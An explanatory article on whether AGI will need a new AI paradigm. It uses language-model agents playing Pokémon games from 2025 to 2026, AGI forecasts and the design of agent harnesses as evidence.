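# Whether AGI soon would need a new AI paradigm: the evidence from Pokémon and other tests of agents

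## What a new paradigm means and why it matters for timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. Researchers and forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, partly because they disagree about whether the AI systems of the mid-2020s can grow into AGI with more computing power and better engineering, or whether AGI requires a different way of building AI. A video game became evidence in this dispute in March 2025, just after the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one of its employees began a public livestream of the model playing Pokémon Red, a role-playing game for children. The model played slowly and badly. In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a widely read forum post, a viewer of the stream drew a lesson about AGI from the model's play.

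The post ends with the author granting that forecasts of AGI within two years may be right, but feeling that "some new paradigm is yet required for them to be right". On this view, AGI arrives by 2027 only if a new paradigm comes first. Someone who accepts this can still expect AGI by 2027 if they expect the new paradigm within a year or so, but not if they expect it in the 2040s.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have also trained, mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), to write out a chain of thought before it answers or acts. In RL, the model tries tasks and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. An agent is a model that acts repeatedly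 in an environment and observes the result of each action. Claude on the livestream was all three. The software around it, called the harness, let it act as an agent by sending it the state of the game and passing its button presses back.

The author found Claude lacking in executive function, meaning the ability to keep goals, set priorities, notice failure and change course. The model already had time to think, tools and a file of notes, but the author judged that it still fell short of a child.

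### Three sizes of change

In this dispute, a new paradigm is a change in how developers build AI systems or in how the systems learn, as opposed to more compute, data or tooling for the existing method. People use the phrase for changes of at least three sizes.

In the largest sense, a new paradigm would replace LLMs. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think the field made a mistake in turning to language models, according to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still come from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. One commenter under the Pokémon post gave a version of LeCun's reason, which is that an animal brain predicts what its senses will report, or a compressed representation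 of it, while an LLM predicts pieces of text. On this view, an LLM with good planning might well finish Pokémon and still be hopeless at driving a car.

A moderate change would keep the neural network, and perhaps the LLM, and add a way of learning that it now lacks. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI employee, described this gap. LLMs learn in two ways. Pretraining, the initial training on huge quantities of text, is slow and its results last. In-context learning, in which the model learns from the text it is given as input, is fast. Aschenbrenner's example is Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Given a textbook and a dictionary of the language, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But a person who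 studies a textbook and practises ends up with a lasting skill, and Aschenbrenner saw no equivalent way to move what a model learns in context back into its weights. Lasting improvement from experience after training is called continual learning.

The smallest change is a new training stage on top of the existing ones. Developers created reasoning models this way in 2024, by taking LLMs they already knew how to make and training them by RL on problems with checkable answers. Another commenter on the Pokémon post expected executive function to come about the same way and thought LLMs were "one algorithmic improvement away" from it. The commenter argued that Claude had simply never had training data for reconsidering its goals, which a child who keeps losing eventually learns to do.

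Because "new paradigm" can mean any of these, the same person can answer both yes and no when asked whether AGI needs one. Astral Codex Ten suggests treating AI methods as a family tree and asking how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's chatbots. The tree's landmarks are neural networks (1950s), modern deep learning (around 2010), the transformer, which is the network design behind LLMs (2017), chatbots (2022) and chain-of-thought reasoning (2024). LeCun wants to move beyond LLMs but stay within deep learning, so whether he wants a new paradigm depends on which of the two the word refers to.

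If a new training stage counts as a new paradigm, even Aschenbrenner believes that AGI needs one. He is a standard example of someone who thinks the present path leads to AGI, and he wrote that forecasting it "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". But in a note to the same essay he says that work over long periods "will require a new kind of training", because the internet has very little text in which somebody records every thought over a month-long project.

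Older statements of the dispute have the same ambiguity. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) gave 70% odds that scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and 30% that LLMs and anything roughly like them would fail. "Algorithmic progress" can include a new training stage and perhaps continual learning, so someone who accepts Patel's odds and someone who insists on a new paradigm may expect the same events.

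### Unhobbling

The Pokémon post describes the missing step as "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's term for algorithmic improvements, beyond training a better base model, that release ability the model already has. A person who had to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, he argues, but would do much better with a scratchpad, without being any smarter. Prompting LLMs to reason step by step gave them a scratchpad, and he estimates that this helped more on mathematical and reasoning problems than a tenfold increase in training compute would.

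He lists several other gains of this kind. Training on human ratings made a small model as popular with raters as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. On SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and between 14% and 23% inside the harness of a coding agent called Devin. The evaluation organisation METR found that one GPT-4 base model's score on its agent tasks rose from 5% to 20% with the training OpenAI had given it by release, and to nearly 40% with later training, tools and harness. These large gains are the best support for the idea that a model's poor performance at a given moment is weak evidence of what it could do.

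In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner thought models were still badly hobbled because they had no long-term memory, could not use a computer as a person does, mostly did not think before answering, and could not complete a week-long project on their own. He estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, and that millions of tokens would correspond to months. He thought "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct itself over that length. He found it "strikingly plausible" that this improvement, combined with a further 100,000-fold rise in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would let models do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also saw a real chance that a shortage of training data would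 stall progress well before AGI.

Part of this came true quickly. The Pokémon post credits Aschenbrenner with predicting reasoning models. Its author admitted in the comments to having doubted him because his essay did not explain how more thinking time would help, though at least one company already had the answer when the essay appeared. The author concluded that the leading companies might also already have a fix for executive function. But Aschenbrenner's list also included long-term memory and sustained independent work, and the livestream showed that a reasoning model was still bad at both nine months later.

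Another weakness of the concept is that calling a fix an "unhobbling" implies the model already had the ability and only needed it released. In his own note on long projects, Aschenbrenner writes instead that the model never learned the skills, because the data did not contain them, and must now learn them. Whether RL releases abilities or creates them is an empirical question that the choice of term can't settle.

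### The argument as three premises

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post of 2024 written partly in response to Aschenbrenner, had already broken the problem into parts. It asks whether the apparent failure of LLMs at general reasoning is real, whether scaling will cure it if so, and whether a harness and tools can make up for it if scaling will not. The argument from Pokémon to long timelines needs a similar chain:

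1. Agents built on current models lack some ability that AGI requires.
2. More scale and ordinary engineering will not supply it.
3. Whatever would supply it is years away.

Several commenters denied the first premise, saying that the failures had some other cause. One recalled being stuck in the first room of Pokémon Red at eight or nine, and guessed that Claude's executive function was close to human but its eyesight and memory were far worse. If that is right, the stream was a poor test of the ability in question.

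Someone who denies the second premise accepts that the gap exists but expects the existing method to close it. One commenter argued that companies had so far spent only a few million dollars on RL and would soon spend orders of magnitude more. Others proposed using separate contexts for navigation, battles and long-term planning. On this view, extending current trends is a sound way to forecast AGI.

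The third premise gets the least attention. Astral Codex Ten grants the first two for the sake of argument but denies this one, arguing that even an advance as large as the LLM could arrive within a few years. Anyone who agrees can think LLMs are a dead end and still expect AGI soon. One reader commented under the Pokémon post that the missing insight might take a year, or ten years or more, and saw no decisive evidence either way.

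The argument depends on all three premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 70%, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 70% if both are. The probability that all three are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If any premise is false, the argument fails, though AGI might still be far off for other reasons, such as a shortage of compute.

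The size of the change also matters, because the second and third premises are in tension. If one more training stage counts as a new paradigm, it is easy to believe that more of the same will not be enough, but hard to believe that the remedy is many years away, since the last such stage came in 2024. A long wait is easier to believe in if the remedy is a replacement for LLMs. The second premise must then claim that no new training stage or added way of learning would be enough, which is a much stronger claim and one that bad play at Pokémon can hardly support. The Pokémon post asserted the first premise, leaned towards the second and left the third open.

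### What forecasters and researchers expect

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 range from the next few years to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its forecasts rely on an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's timelines had shortened slightly again, and his colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All the August figures assume that development goes as fast as is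 technically feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, from a survey in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, while the median for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* collects forecasts that fall between these, including about a 50% chance by 2030 from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a 50% chance by 2033 from the forecasting site Metaculus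 in February 2026, each using its own definition of AGI.

Definitions do not explain the whole spread in forecasts. The AI Futures Project sets a higher bar for AGI's abilities than the Forecasting Research Institute does, and Halstead thinks AGI is quite unlikely to arrive more than five years after the Automated Coder once AI also speeds up hardware research. Neither group's forecasting record settles the matter. FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. The surveyed panels have tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters did so on three earlier benchmarks.

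Few surveys have asked researchers about the second premise directly. The best known is in a report on the future of AI research that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published in the same month as the Pokémon post. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the 475 respondents were academic and 19% corporate, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that over 60% believed human-like reasoning would need a large symbolic component, meaning explicit rules and symbols alongside learned weights, so many of them probably had a big change in mind. But answers to the scaling question don't show how big a change respondents thought was needed, or when they expected AGI. A respondent who wanted one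 more training stage could have answered "unlikely", and so could one who wanted to abandon LLMs.

The 76% also reflects opinion in a mostly academic sample, at a time when reasoning models were a few months old. Members of the report's team discussed AGI again that December, in a video included in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), but they did not poll the field again. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is more recent, but its AGI question was about when such a system would exist, whatever method produced it.

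## How language models fared at Pokémon, 2025 to 2026

Pokémon Red is a role-playing game for the Game Boy, a handheld console of the 1990s. The player guides a child through a fictional region called Kanto, drawn from above in coarse pixels, and catches creatures to train for turn-based battles. To finish, the player must win badges from eight gym leaders, cross a cave called Victory Road, then beat four elite trainers and a champion. The game has no time limit, and a player whose whole team faints returns to the last Pokémon Center they used, where the team recovers.

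Few battles are hard for a player with a decent team. The game is difficult mostly because the player has to find the way and remember which tasks depend on which. Mt. Moon, an early cave, is a maze on several levels. In Silph Co., an office tower, the player needs a Card Key that lies on one of the many floors. The player also has to pick up a set of gold teeth in a park called the Safari Zone and return them to their owner, who gives the move Strength in exchange. Much later, the player needs Strength to push the boulders that open Victory Road.

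David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, told Engadget in *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he chose the game to learn how Claude copes with very long tasks. He began in June 2024 as a side project, inspired partly by Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream on which more than a million people steered a single game by typing commands into a chat. He repeated the test with each major new Claude model. Because he already knew that Claude could follow instructions, he gave it no written route and tried to help it as little as possible. He still had to add an overlay to the picture and let Claude read some of the game's memory, because it misread the pixel art. Dianne Na Penn, who leads research for Anthropic's product team, told The Information that multiple-choice benchmarks cannot show how well a model pursues a goal, much as an SAT score does not show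 how smart somebody is.

Claude played Pokémon poorly at first. Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?* reports that in June 2024 it kept trying to run from battles it could not leave, got stuck in a corner and wrote a letter asking for a reset. By October it could beat its rival and leave its home town. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking*, published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, charted the progress of successive models, from Claude 3.0 Sonnet, which never left the house where the game begins, to 3.7 Sonnet, which won three badges.

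Anthropic presented this as showing glimmers of systems that succeed "not just through training but with generalized reasoning", according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can't beat Pokémon*. So viewers who drew conclusions about AGI from the stream were responding to a claim Anthropic had made.

### Claude's runs on Pokémon Red

Followers of the ClaudePlaysPokemon stream measure progress in steps. A step is one round in which the model reads the game's state, reasons and sends input.

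| Model | Period | Furthest point | Steps and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | from mid-2024 | Second town, in Anthropic's comparison | Still there after 14,000 steps |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | from February 2025 | Three badges in Anthropic's own test; two in the second streamed run | Second streamed run abandoned at 35,000 steps; 78 and 69 hours in Mt. Moon in two runs |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | mid to late 2025 | No further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet | Faster to the same obstacles |
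| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 to February 2026 | All eight badges, then stuck in Victory Road | About 230,000 steps, including 50,000 in Silph Co. and 112,000 in the Cinnabar Mansion |
| Opus 4.6 | from February 2026 | Stuck in Victory Road | Got there in about 30,000 steps |
| Opus 4.7 | to May 2026 | Finished the game | Step count not comparable with the others |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first streamed run, a trial, ended after the model had filled its notes with falsehoods and become fixated on searching the southern wall of one city. On its second run, it took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, won two badges and reached Vermilion City. It then got stuck because it had not worked out that it needed to talk to a character called Bill, and the developer ended the run at 35,000 steps. On the third run, it spent 69 hours in and around Mt. Moon. For part of that time it was convinced that a road led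 round the cave, and whenever it wandered inside, it deliberately let its team faint to get out.

For most of 2025, newer models reached the middle of the game faster but got stuck at the same two obstacles: the hideout of the villainous Team Rocket and the gym led by Erika. Opus 4.5 got past both. It circled the gym for about 8,000 steps without finding the entrance, then gave up and completed the hideout. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the entrance almost immediately.

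Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co. after about 29,000 steps. It then spent more than 50,000 steps inside, repeatedly ignoring the key on the floor, before picking it up on one visit for no reason viewers could see. The Safari Zone, which viewers had dreaded, took only about 8,000 steps. The Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open and close barriers, took 112,000, nearly half of the run. The model won all eight badges and was still pushing boulders in Victory Road when Opus 4.6 replaced it.

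Opus 4.6 covered the same ground in about an eighth of the steps, then spent months in Victory Road. Opus 4.7 solved the boulder puzzles and lost a close match to the champion. It then bought healing items and won in May 2026, about fifteen months after the stream began. People who followed the stream closely attributed the win to a series of moderate improvements rather than a big leap from Opus 4.7's two predecessors.

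Newer models got much further than older ones in the same number of steps. Comparing them at equal steps is fairer than comparing how far each got overall, because some had much more time than others. Opus 4.5 spent longer in Silph Co. alone than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had for its whole second run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two badges when that run ended at 35,000 steps. By about 30,000 steps, Opus 4.5 was in Silph Co. and Opus 4.6 was at Victory Road. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares models at 14,000 steps, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and Opus 4.6 had three badges. Newer models also seem to have needed fewer steps to get through Mt. Moon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours there, which is roughly 20,000 steps at its third-run pace of about 250 an hour, while Opus 4.5 needed about 1,000 steps.

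Opus 4.7 does not fit into this series because its harness let it send longer sequences of button presses in each step. It could therefore cover more ground per step without playing any better, and it may even have pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get as far. Hershey had also changed the harness between earlier models, sometimes giving more help and sometimes less. Without runs of the old models in the new harness, nobody can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

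Each model also played only one or a few games, and luck matters in a game this long. Opus 4.7, for example, happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave. Earlier Claude models had used Dig when confused, which reset the puzzles they were working on. Cost is one reason so few runs exist. In *Research Notes*, a developer who ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on the game put the price of 50,000 steps at about $1,500, and did not want to spend that much to get Claude through Mt. Moon.

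### Claude Fable 5 and later runs

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Fable 5, had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". According to Anthropic, the model worked from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools. If this is accurate, the result is much stronger than Opus 4.7's a month earlier. Anthropic published a time-lapse of the whole game, but not the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. Press reports such as Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* repeat the company's description and add no evidence.

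FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red for a later console, is not quite the same test. In the original, many children did not recognise the doormat in the first room as an exit, though it was the only way out. The makers of FireRed changed the doormat, and they may have changed other confusing things too.

Qingze Hu, an independent developer, checked part of Anthropic's claim. Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) describes a harness of about 800 lines of code that shows Fable 5 a screenshot and the model's own notes at each step. The model can only press buttons and rewrite the notes. In a single run in July, on a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, the model won the first badge after 1,785 steps at a cost of $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 steps, when the model had three Pokémon and was on the road to Mt. Moon.

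The run was too short to support Hu's inference that finishing the game would depend on budget rather than capability. It covered roughly a tenth of the main story and ended before any of the places where earlier models had been stuck for weeks. Hu's estimate that a full game would take tens of thousands of steps and a few thousand dollars is also uncertain, because it depends on how progress is measured. Scaling up from a tenth of the story gives 20,000 steps and about $735. Scaling up from the game's internal clock, which had advanced only 19 minutes of the roughly 25 hours a human player takes, gives about 158,000 steps and $5,800.

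Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that in August Fable 5 played 2,000 steps of Pokémon Sapphire, which is set in another region, and progressed faster than it had in FireRed. In September a model called Jev, which is not a language model, began Pokémon Red and finished it in under a week, though Claude Opus 5 had to keep correcting the software around it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5*.

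### Memorised walkthroughs

Fans have been publishing guides to these games for nearly thirty years, and LLMs learn from the guides in pretraining. In March 2025 a commenter asked why Claude was not using them. Claude had a good deal of knowledge about the game but often used it badly. It recalled that Route 4 leads to the next city, but not that the route continues on the far side of Mt. Moon, so it looked for a nonexistent way round the cave. For this reason, Hershey told the model in its prompt to trust its notes over its memory. Later models recalled more and used it better, including the rough position of dungeon exits and important items. They still made mistakes from memory. In one city every model at first mistook the Pokémon Center for a shop, because later games in the series give shops a blue roof.

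The harness gave Fable 5 no hidden information about the game, but Hu's logs show the model using what it already knew, much as if it were following a guide. At step 78 it wrote in its notes that its rival would pick the creature Charmander and that it would have to fetch a package, Oak's Parcel, from a shop in Viridian City. It did not receive the parcel until 141 steps later. Hu had told the model in the prompt, in capital letters, not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games. The place names on the screen were in Chinese, but the model used the original English names in its notes and reasoning. Hu concludes that a prompt cannot switch off such knowledge, because it already affects how the model interprets what is on the screen.

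To see how Fable 5 would play without a guide, Hu needed a game it knew less well. The model remembered the details of Pokémon Crystal's region only vaguely. It started that game over three times and never got past one early road in 763 steps. Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* (2026) reports a better test, which used a fan-made game, Pokémon Team Rocket Edition. The game's Chinese translation had come out only that January, and the model had no walkthrough to recall. Hu kept the same harness and limit of 2,000 steps.

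| Measure over 2,000 steps | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in hours of human play | 2.5 to 3 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Text the model wrote (tokens) | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times it wrote that something was "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

Fable 5 made about a third as much progress, at one and a half times the cost. It could still learn. After losing a battle to another recruit, it wrote a plan for the rematch, trained and won. But it also walked past a Pokémon Center while facing it, and hours later, when it needed to go there for a task, it could not find the way back.

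Hu admits that the gap between the two games is only a rough measure of how much the guides helped. The fan-made game opens in a warehouse maze that is harder to navigate than FireRed's first villages, and there was only one run of each game. As a next experiment, Hu proposes rearranging FireRed's map without changing its appearance, so that the model's memory would mislead it. For now, the evidence suggests that memorised guides account for a substantial part of Fable 5's pace in FireRed.

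Learning from game guides cannot explain the whole improvement from one Claude model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also learned from guides and knew the gym leaders and their order, but it did not get far. The later models must have become better at using what they knew, or at something else the game requires.

Training on video games is another possible explanation. Engadget reported in spring 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not been trained to play Pokémon Red, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement of Fable 5 whether it had trained that model on video games. There are two reasons to doubt that Anthropic trained its models on Pokémon in particular. Claude's progress on the stream was slow and gradual, and Anthropic kept its harness sparse even after Google's and OpenAI's models had finished Pokémon games before Claude, although a richer harness would have been an easier way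 to win. Neither reason rules out training on other games, which a commenter had suggested in March 2025 as a way to teach models to make a plan and keep to it.

Whether a model practised on similar games before finishing Pokémon matters for the argument about paradigms. Success after such practice shows that RL can fill a gap once developers have noticed it. If the model had no such practice, its general ability to pursue long goals has probably improved, which is better evidence about tasks that nobody thought to train for.

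### From the stream to a missing paradigm

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* inferred by elimination that the part Claude 3.7 Sonnet lacked was executive function, and that the method that had produced the other parts would not produce this one within two years. The model already had thinking time, tools, notes and a second copy of Claude to criticise the notes. It played battles fairly well, but it would decide that it had achieved a goal when it had not. On the third run, it deleted its notes on Mt. Moon because it wrongly believed it was past the cave. It could train its team or move forward, but struggled to do both together. One of the author's friends, who had watched the stream a lot, thought that the model would have got ten times further with a person giving it guidance about once an hour.

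The post also argues from evolution. Squirrels are reasonably good at holding on to a goal and keeping track of their situation, so much of this ability must be old and basic, and there must have been strong pressure to evolve it. Companies had strong financial reasons to give LLMs the same ability but had not managed to do so. On this view, that failure was more telling than a failure at advanced mathematics would have been, since most people cannot do advanced mathematics either.

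The post's argument by elimination fails because it did not rule out two other obstacles. Claude had notes and could see the screen, but it used the notes badly and saw poorly, and either problem might have been what held it back. The post also conceded that 3.7 Sonnet did much better than 3.5, and that 3.0 had been hopeless. That trend gives some reason to expect further improvement.

Later results weaken the inference but do not refute it. Models from the same family finished the game, and Anthropic announced no change of method that would count as a new paradigm in either of the larger senses. But developers do not publish most of what they change in training. The flat stretch in 2025 followed by Opus 4.5's advance could reflect a new training stage, or it could reflect steady improvement, because the game has bottlenecks. A model slightly too weak to get into Erika's gym stays outside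 it for months, while a slightly stronger one gets in and its accumulated improvement becomes visible all at once. The post's claim was also about AGI within two years, and finishing a children's game is at most a small part of what that would require.

### The dispute over the human baseline

The post estimated that Claude took about 140 hours of play to win three badges in Pokémon Red. It compared this with the 26 hours people take to finish the game, according to HowLongToBeat, a website where players enter their own times.

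Several commenters rejected the 26-hour figure for human players because it covers only people who finished the game and cared enough to record their time. One doubted that even half of those who have played a Pokémon game ever finished it. The author replied that keen players were a fair comparison because Claude had instructions to finish, never lost interest and had extensive knowledge of Pokémon. The author also remembered beating the game as a child in about that time. The commenter accepted most of this but pointed out that the figure still omits people who tried hard and failed, and probably some who were embarrassed by how long they took.

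Others said that children get stuck in the same ways. Besides the commenter who could not get out of the first room, one player mistook the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall. Another thought the game was over when the whole team fainted near Mt. Moon, and deleted the save file. A third played a Japanese edition at about six without knowing Japanese, and eventually gave up at a character blocking a bridge. Children can also ask a friend or a parent, or look in a guide, which Claude could not do. One commenter who had tested games before release added that games seem intuitive to people only because their makers watch players get stuck and then remove the obstacles.

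One good reply came from a commenter who had played such games as a child without understanding English. The commenter had also pressed buttons at random to find out what they did, but was confident that it had taken fewer actions than Claude needed. After failing five times in roughly the same way, the commenter had tried something else. The critic who started the exchange later admitted that few people would have objected to "worse than a 9 year old". Somebody proposed streaming a six-year-old playing without help, which would have been more informative than the argument.

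The dispute makes little difference to the comparison of speed, because both models were slower than any plausible human baseline. Even if an ordinary child needed four times as long as the website's players, the child would finish in about 100 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had three badges after 140 hours. Opus 4.5 took just over 300 hours for its first 49,000 steps. At that pace, its 230,000 steps would take about 1,400 hours, and it still had not finished the game.

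If healthy children also get stuck for days because they misunderstand what a doormat does, getting stuck does not by itself show that a mind lacks executive function. Claude differed from the children in how long it repeated the same failed attempts before trying something new, and viewers noticed clear improvement in this in the later models.

### What became of the predictions

In March 2025 a commenter who expected spending on RL to grow by orders of magnitude predicted that a model would finish Pokémon Red in less than three months, and that everybody who had moved their AGI forecasts later because of the stream would have to move them back. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game, in May 2025, with much more help from its harness. On a generous reading the prediction therefore came true, but Claude, the model that everybody was discussing, missed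 the deadline by almost a year. Metaculus forecasters were also too optimistic in 2025 about when Claude would finish, though from February 2026 they mostly expected May or June.

The commenter who thought LLMs were one algorithmic improvement away from executive function would not have been surprised by a solution within a year. A year later, Opus 4.6 was stuck in Victory Road, and the win came about two months after that. The timing was nearly right, but it is unclear whether a single improvement was responsible. Over three models, viewers saw several abilities improve at different rates, including sight, the use of notes and willingness to abandon a failing plan. That looks more like many improvements than one, although only Anthropic could say whether a single change in training caused them all.

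The reply to that comment gave a range of one year, if somebody had a stunning insight, to ten years or more. If the prediction was about Pokémon, one year was close. But the range was so wide that almost no outcome would have counted against it. The commenter was also talking about executive function in general, and completing a game does not show that anybody has solved that.

Another commenter expected a company to succeed eventually and planned to raise two objections when it did: that the setup had kept the model on rails, and that the training data had included the whole online conversation about how an LLM should beat Pokémon. The first objection fits the Gemini run of May 2025 better than the Claude runs. By the time Opus 4.7 won, Hershey had removed the critic and much of the advice in the prompt, though he had also added tools for zooming in and for keeping screenshots. According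 to Anthropic, Fable 5 had even less help. The second objection has held up better. Hu's logs do not show Fable 5 using anybody's advice to LLMs, but they do show it recalling the game's plot in advance, and its progress fell sharply in the fan-made game, whose plot it could not recall.

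## How much the software around the model contributes

Every language model that has finished a Pokémon game has used a harness, software that presses the buttons and carries information from one call to the next, because a model can't do either on its own. Some harnesses helped far more than others, and a finished game is weak evidence about the model if the harness solved most of the game's problems for it. But if a modest harness can make a hopeless player competent, then part of the gap that viewers saw in March 2025 came from the software, and engineers could close that part without a new paradigm.

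### One step of play

Hershey published a basic version of the harness from the Claude stream. *Research Notes*, whose author ran three models on Pokémon Red in April 2025, describes that harness with the author's own additions. One step goes like this:

1. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The harness reads some facts straight from the emulator's memory, such as the name of the place the character is in.
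2. The harness takes a screenshot and draws on it. It writes coordinates on the squares of the map, and colours them cyan where the character can walk, red where it can't, and maroon where somebody is standing.
3. The model receives the marked screenshot, a text description of the state of the game, and the conversation so far.
4. The model writes out some reasoning and then calls a tool. It can press buttons or name a square on the screen to walk to.
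5. The harness passes the buttons to the emulator. If the model named a square, the harness works out the path and presses the buttons for it. Then the next step begins.

Engadget describes a moment from the original stream when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran into a wild Zubat, a bat-like creature, while heading to square (24,24). The model wrote a short paragraph recalling its strategy of fleeing from such battles to save resources, pressed one button, and looked at the game again.

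The conversation eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text and images a model can take into account at once. The harness then has the model write a summary and continues from it. In the April experiment, as on the Claude and Gemini streams, the harness also used a critic, a second call to the model with its own prompt. The critic looks for signs that the player is stuck and offers hints.

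Richer harnesses add more components. Each covers a particular weakness.

| Component | What it does | Weakness it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Location tag | States where the character is | Models invent a location and act on it |
| Walkable-tile overlay | Colours the squares the character can and can't enter | Models can't tell floor from wall in pixel art |
| Minimap | Shows which parts of an area the character has explored | Models don't remember where they have been |
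| Pathfinder | Works out a route and walks it | Models fail at routes more complicated than a straight line |
| Critic | Reviews recent play and gives hints | Models repeat a failed plan without noticing |
| Code execution | Lets the model write and run small programs | Models are unreliable at exact calculation |

The location tag only supplies a fact that a child would pick up from the screen, while a pathfinder takes over part of the playing. The minimap seems to have done some of both. After Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Pokémon Blue in May 2025, its stream kept running, and the model went back to Mt. Moon and got lost. A viewer suggested that the minimap's unexplored areas had drawn the model in the right direction on its first visit, but that it had since explored them all. If so, the minimap had helped the model choose where to go as well as recording where it had been.

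### Three models on nearly the same harness

*Research Notes* started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added components one at a time. The first was a tool for walking to a chosen square. Claude almost never used it, partly because it couldn't identify individual squares, so the author wrote coordinates on the screenshot.

The author next let the model attach labels to squares, which then stayed on the map. This had a small, immediate benefit, since Claude no longer forgot that it had seen a Pokémon Center when it got lost on the way to the door. But the prompt had to push Claude firmly to place labels at all, and an occasional wrong label, such as "entrance" on bare ground, could distract it for hundreds of steps.

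The author then marked the squares the model had recently visited, or every square it had ever visited if it had made no progress for a while, to push it towards new ground. The marks helped only slightly at first, but they helped more once the prompt described the task as a "depth-first search", which means following one branch of a maze to its end before going back to try another. Claude made a credible attempt at this in Viridian Forest but abandoned it just short of the exit.

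The coloured overlay reduced, but did not eliminate, the time models spent walking into tables and looking for doors in open ground. The critic often got a model out of a loop. It occasionally reinforced a false belief from the conversation, but on balance it helped. Asking the models to draw maps in text characters probably did harm, because the maps were often nonsense.

The experiment shows a limit to what a harness can do, since the models did not always use the correct information they were given. The location tag came from the game's memory, but the models would reason that it was wrong until the prompt included a warning that it was always right. o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, misremembered the position of three balls on a table by a couple of squares and searched the wrong spot for hundreds of steps, even though every new screenshot showed nothing there. Extra prompting did not fix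 this.

The author would not name a best model. Claude had the worst vision but dropped false beliefs most readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro's vision was somewhat better, which may have mattered mainly because it might recognise a tree blocking the way to one gym, which Claude could not pick out. o3 produced some of the most impressive play, going straight to the stairs in the opening room on one attempt, but then got stuck on its own mistakes for longer than the others.

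Even this harness differed slightly between the three models. Claude received the state of the game in about seven separate pieces of text. Gemini did not reliably notice the picture unless the text came before it as one long string. o3 tended to ignore what the tools returned, so the author moved that information into a follow-up message. A harness built for one model can therefore put another at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to planning ability.

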